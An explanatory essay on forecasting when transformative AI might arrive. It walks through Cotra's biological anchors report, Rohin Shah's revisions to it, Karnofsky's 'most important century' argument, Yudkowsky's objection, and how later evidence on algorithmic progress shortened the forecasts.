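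Shah noted that nearly everything depends on AI being able to automate almost every task. He called the resulting loop "the automation version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which an AI builds better AIs. He preferred to think in terms of automation when predicting how AI would spread through the world, and in terms of agents with goals when asking how alignment might fail. He warned that he was not an economist.

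Later work largely supports the conditional claim. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that standard models often predict explosive growth if AI can do most or all tasks, but that strict regulation could prevent it. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a survey that Shah recommended, adds that automating research may not be enough for such growth without automating production too. None of this shows when AI will be able to replace workers. Todd found no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. Most forecasters had expected this, but the same forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

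Alignment Newsletter #166, in October 2021, covered a broader argument by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky claimed that this could be the most important century in history. Cold Takes' *Most important century* admitted that the idea has a "wacky, sci-fi feel", but argued that the alternatives are strange too. If civilization takes 100,000 years to spread through the galaxy, we still live in the most important 100,000 years out of billions. Someone could reply that civilization will never spread through the galaxy, but being 99% sure of that would require knowing what prevents it.

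Karnofsky then used economic growth to narrow the period down to a century. At 2% a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years of such growth, the galaxy would have to hold several economies the size of today's for every atom in it. So at most about 82 centuries can have growth this fast, including ours.

Shah especially liked this argument because it relied on no controversial facts about AI. He had been uneasy about how grand claims about AGI sounded, and felt "significantly more comfortable" with them afterwards. He still found it suspicious that we are so near the beginning of a civilization that could last for billions of years, and thought someone might conclude from this that we live in a simulation or are almost certain to go extinct.

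He also thought the argument showed that 2% growth "very likely cannot last much longer". On the timescale of Karnofsky's calculation, "much longer" can mean thousands of years, and growth could end by slowing down instead of exploding. The argument makes AGI this century easier to take seriously, but it fits Shah's timeline of two decades and Hanson's timeline of centuries equally well.

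## Cotra's biological anchors and Shah's revision of them

Alignment Newsletter #121, in October 2020, covered Cotra's draft report, which supplied the compute estimate that the debate over short and long timelines had lacked. Her central assumption was that a neural network that uses about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative AI (TAI) once trained.

For each year, Cotra compared the compute required to train such a network, which falls as algorithms improve, with the compute available, which rises as hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow. The chance that someone can train a transformative model in a given year is the chance that the compute required is less than the compute available. Shah states this correctly early in #121 but reverses the comparison in a later sentence.

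### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's figure for the brain drew heavily on work by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimation. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), in which Scott Alexander drew on Shah's summary of Cotra, gives the simplest version of the argument. A brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and a signal counts as about one FLOP, which makes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith's other methods gave a very wide range of estimates. Scaling up from models of the retina, for example, gave anything from 10¹² to 10²⁰. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ was enough to match the brain, given the right software. Bergal, who summarized the report for #118, found nothing in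 his estimates to disagree with.

Cotra also took 10¹⁵ as her median for the brain, but she couldn't use it directly, because the same calculation in 1980 would have given the same answer even though algorithms were much worse then. She needed to know how 2020's algorithms compared with the brain's, and she had little evidence. Christiano had found that human-made devices tend to use 100 to 1,000 times more energy than their natural counterparts. But DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and Cotra thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. A transformative model could also do without many skills that evolution gave people. She settled on ten times the brain's figure, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with much wider uncertainty.

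Cotra next estimated the network's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. She assumed that the network would produce an output between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, and that each parameter would use 1 to 100 FLOP per output. The resulting median is about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

Bigger networks need more data. Published results disagreed about how much more, and Cotra's median was that data grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, so a tenfold larger network needs about 6.3 times as much. For her network this comes to about 10¹³ data points. Each one costs as much as running the model for the effective horizon, *H*, the number of subjective seconds it must act before it gets one meaningful piece of feedback. So the training run takes:

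10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 10¹³ data points × *H* seconds = 10²⁹ × *H* FLOP.

Cotra's own distributions are centred on 10³⁰ × *H*. Shah suspected this was because she had calculated with whole distributions, while he had only multiplied the medians.

*H* could fall anywhere in a very wide range. A language model learns something from every word, so its horizon is about a second, but a model that learns research by doing research might wait years to find out whether a project worked. A long task doesn't always require a long horizon. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a model that practises only writing the next sentence of a half-finished essay. If it gets good enough at that, it can write an entire essay without having practised on one from start to finish. According to Karnofsky, the report's technical reviewers found *H* its most contentious part.

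### Six anchors

Cotra split the possible horizons into three ranges and added three estimates based on other biological quantities. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain does in 32 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only ten times what AlphaStar's training took. If that were enough, TAI should already have been possible or very close in 2020. Neural networks had few major economic uses then, so Cotra gave this anchor little weight. The evolution anchor multiplies the time since neurons appeared (10¹⁶ seconds) by the number of animals alive at once (10²⁰) and the computation each does (10⁵ FLOP per second). The genome anchor keeps the calculation above but replaces the network's parameters with the 7.5 × 10⁸ that the human genome could hold, and assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years.

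| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 algorithms, in FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴, before an upward adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10²⁹ to 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 10³² to 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁵ to 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | about 10³³ | 10% |
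| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | – | 10% |

The neural network rows use Shah's 10²⁹; Cotra's own figures for those rows are ten times higher. Each weight is her probability that the anchor describes the way to succeed with the least compute. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, so even the neural network path that needs the least compute would take a million times as much.

### When could anyone afford it?

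Cotra spent less effort on the other side of the comparison. The compute needed to match a 2012 result on ImageNet had halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress on a transformative model, because nobody could yet measure how efficiently such a model was being trained, and chose a halving time of two to three years. She also capped the total gain from algorithms at somewhere between tenfold and 100,000-fold. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. She assumed the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, in line with the trend in "AI and Compute", and that spending would then double every two years. She based the ceiling on spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, assuming a country could put 1% of GDP into AI for five years and use a fifth of that total for the final training run.

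A simplified version shows how these trends combine. It uses the middle of Cotra's range for algorithms, starts from AlphaStar's price of about $1 for 10¹⁷ FLOP, and sets 1% of GDP at $200 billion in 2020 with 3% growth. It leaves out the leveling off of her curves.

| | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that anyone would spend on one run | $180 billion | $490 billion |
| FLOP that this buys | 5 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³² |
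| Saving from better algorithms | 256-fold | 4,100-fold |
| Equivalent with 2020 algorithms | 1.2 × 10³³ | 8 × 10³⁵ |
| Longest affordable horizon, at Cotra's 10³⁰ FLOP per second | 20 minutes | 9 days |

In this version, the short-horizon path becomes affordable by about 2040 and most of the medium-horizon range by 2050. Cotra's full model gives a median of 2052.

Cotra's model estimates the year in which someone would be able and willing to pay for the training run for transformative AI (TAI), not the year TAI would arrive. TAI could come later if data or training environments are lacking, unforeseen technical problems arise, or regulation or a catastrophe stalls research. It could come earlier through a cheaper route, such as a collection of specialised services, or a model that is superhuman at some things and poor at others. Cotra guessed that these factors roughly cancelled out and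 rounded the median for TAI to 2050. She considered 2040 the most aggressive plausible median and 2080 the most conservative.

### Shah's four changes

Shah "really liked" the report. He usually uses quantitative models to inform his intuitions, but after making four changes, he adopted this one's output as his own timeline.

Shah dropped the genome anchor because he saw no reason to expect the scaling laws of ordinary neural networks to hold for such a compact model. That anchor's 10³³ FLOP becomes affordable around 2040 by the rough arithmetic above, which is before Cotra's median, so dropping it pushes the date slightly later by itself.

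Shah moved weight towards shorter horizons, with 30% on short, 40% on medium and 10% on long, which brings the forecast date forward. Even if scientists need a year of work to produce the equivalent of one data point, a year of 40-hour weeks is only 2,000 hours, or about 7 × 10⁶ seconds. That is near the bottom of the long range, and Shah thought it a very conservative overestimate. His three weights leave 20% for the lifetime anchor, the evolution anchor and the chance that no path works. Cotra gave these 25%, so he must have reduced their total.

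Shah's lower forecast for spending pushes the date back. If the final training run costs a tenth of the whole project, a $1 billion run in 2025 implies a $10 billion project, about 40% of Google's annual research and development spending when Shah wrote. He didn't rule that out, but it seemed "remarkably high" to him for something due within five years. He read Cotra's spending figures as closer to upper bounds than to predictions.

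Finally, he added time for making models aligned, robust and reliable, and for a public backlash that might delay deployment. This alone would have moved his median for TAI from 2050 to 2055 or 2060. One commenter doubted that alignment would cause much delay, because a trading company could profit from an unaligned model as long as it limited the loss on each trade. Shah replied that he didn't see how a trading system could have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution.

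With all four changes, the median was about 2055. The last change alone accounts for at least five years, so the other three must have roughly cancelled each other out or moved the date a little earlier.

Fourteen months earlier, Shah had given AGI a 50% chance by 2039. The two estimates have different targets, but this explains only part of the gap. TAI could come before AGI, but regulation and public opposition could also delay AGI's transformative effects for some years, and Shah's fourth change was partly about such delays. Issue #121 doesn't mention the earlier number. The estimate probably changed because Shah had admitted in 2019 that he had no good reason to believe compute would grow enough, and Cotra had now worked out how long that growth might take.

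### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted human-level AI by about 2010, the year he expected supercomputers to match the brain. Supercomputers reached the level he had specified in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argued that Moravec's mistake was more basic than leaving out the compute needed for training. AIs will use computation differently from brains, he argued, just as they use energy quite differently. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI by asking when computers will have 20 watts of power.

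Yudkowsky also thought that Cotra's assumption of a steady halving in the compute required did not account for new methods. It seemed to imply that researchers could have matched the best AI of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times the compute, when in 2006 they could barely train a network more than a few layers deep. He also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 report did with its estimate of 2050.

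In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy raises one good objection, asking how he can know that 2050 is too late an estimate if computation in brains reveals nothing about AGI. Yudkowsky conceded "some justice" in this and separated two claims: the method is nearly uninformative, and his own model of AI progress points to an earlier date.

Karnofsky replied that Cotra had never assumed that deep learning would produce TAI. He argued that her estimate works as a soft upper bound, because by the time anyone can afford the brute-force route, somebody will have taken it or found a cheaper one. He gave little weight to Platt's law, since his own median was forty years away and some people who used the same report had medians of fifteen years or less. He even thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 had done well, because if TAI arrives around 2060, that forecast was much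 better than the usual view that TAI was nowhere in sight.

This is a good defence of using the report as a bound, but a weaker defence of Shah's decision to adopt its output, with small changes, as his best guess about the date. Cotra herself treated the result as a rough central estimate because she thought the reasons for an earlier date and for a later one were about equally strong.

Christiano gave some evidence from chess that bears on Yudkowsky's point about 2006. With twenty years of software improvements, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. But the old programs basically can't reach the 2015 standard, however much compute they get. Progress in algorithms therefore looks modest on old tasks but enormous on new ones.

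### The inputs since 2020

Shah returned to the model in Alignment Newsletter #173, in July 2022. DeepMind had found that existing language models were too large for the data they had trained on. Its new model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher and four times the data, and it performed better with the same compute. The finding implied that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which raises Cotra's exponent for that relationship from 0.8 to 1.

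Shah pointed out that this could move forecasts in either direction. Anyone extrapolating AI progress should expect TAI sooner, because the same compute now produces a better model. In Cotra's framework, a network of a given size now needs more data and so more compute, which makes TAI arrive later unless a smaller network would be enough, and Shah wasn't sure it would be. The delay is modest. Scaling from GPT-3's 10¹¹ parameters to 3 × 10¹⁴ takes about five times as much data with an exponent of 1 as with 0.8. In the rough table above, compute nearly doubles each year in the 2040s, so a fivefold increase adds about two and a half years.

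The model already contained a much larger error, an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on both spending and the price of compute, but algorithms had been getting about 3 times as efficient each year, while her halving time implied about 1.3 times. With some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute, which counts both hardware and algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, that growth rate gives 2 × 10³³ by 2030, more than the rough table's figure for 2040. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, its median for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

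Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on algorithms. She relied mainly on the ImageNet study, which measured how little computation newer programs needed to match a result from 2012. As with chess in 1995, measuring progress on an old task misses most of it. She then lowered the rate further, though even the unadjusted figure, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been too low.

Cotra's spreadsheet let readers test such assumptions, but this didn't expose the problem. In 2022 Alexander tried faster algorithms, and at the same time slowed the fall in hardware prices, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth and changed the weights. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He concluded that his changes "don't really do much", though some of them had pushed in opposite directions.

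The comparison also counts against Shah's lower spending forecast. Spending rose about as fast as Cotra expected, a pace Shah had thought too fast for a median forecast, though growth rates can't show whether any single run had cost $1 billion by 2025.

His horizon weights look better. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Shah said that developers won't run reinforcement learning over year-long attempts at a task, but perhaps "over a week or a month at most". His point was about whether training would give AIs dangerous long-term goals, not about timelines. But the effective horizon can't be longer than the attempt, and a month is about 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds, just above the bottom of the long range.

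Alexander draws a different lesson about horizons. He considers the shortest horizon ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. But those task lengths come from the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a task takes a human expert, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback in training. A model with a short horizon can therefore do a long task, as Karnofsky's essay writer does.

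Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, though not because of a new paradigm. Alexander finds that scaling has mostly continued to work and that nothing has replaced deep learning.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040, the edge of the range she had called plausible two years earlier. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. About a month later, by then at METR, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative".

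Others were revising in the same direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises its author's probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. A second-hand summary of that post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, puts Cotra's date for "AI research parity" at early 2030. Parity is roughly the point at which a developer would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. A company could reach it well before AI changes the wider economy, so the date doesn't directly replace her 2050 estimate.
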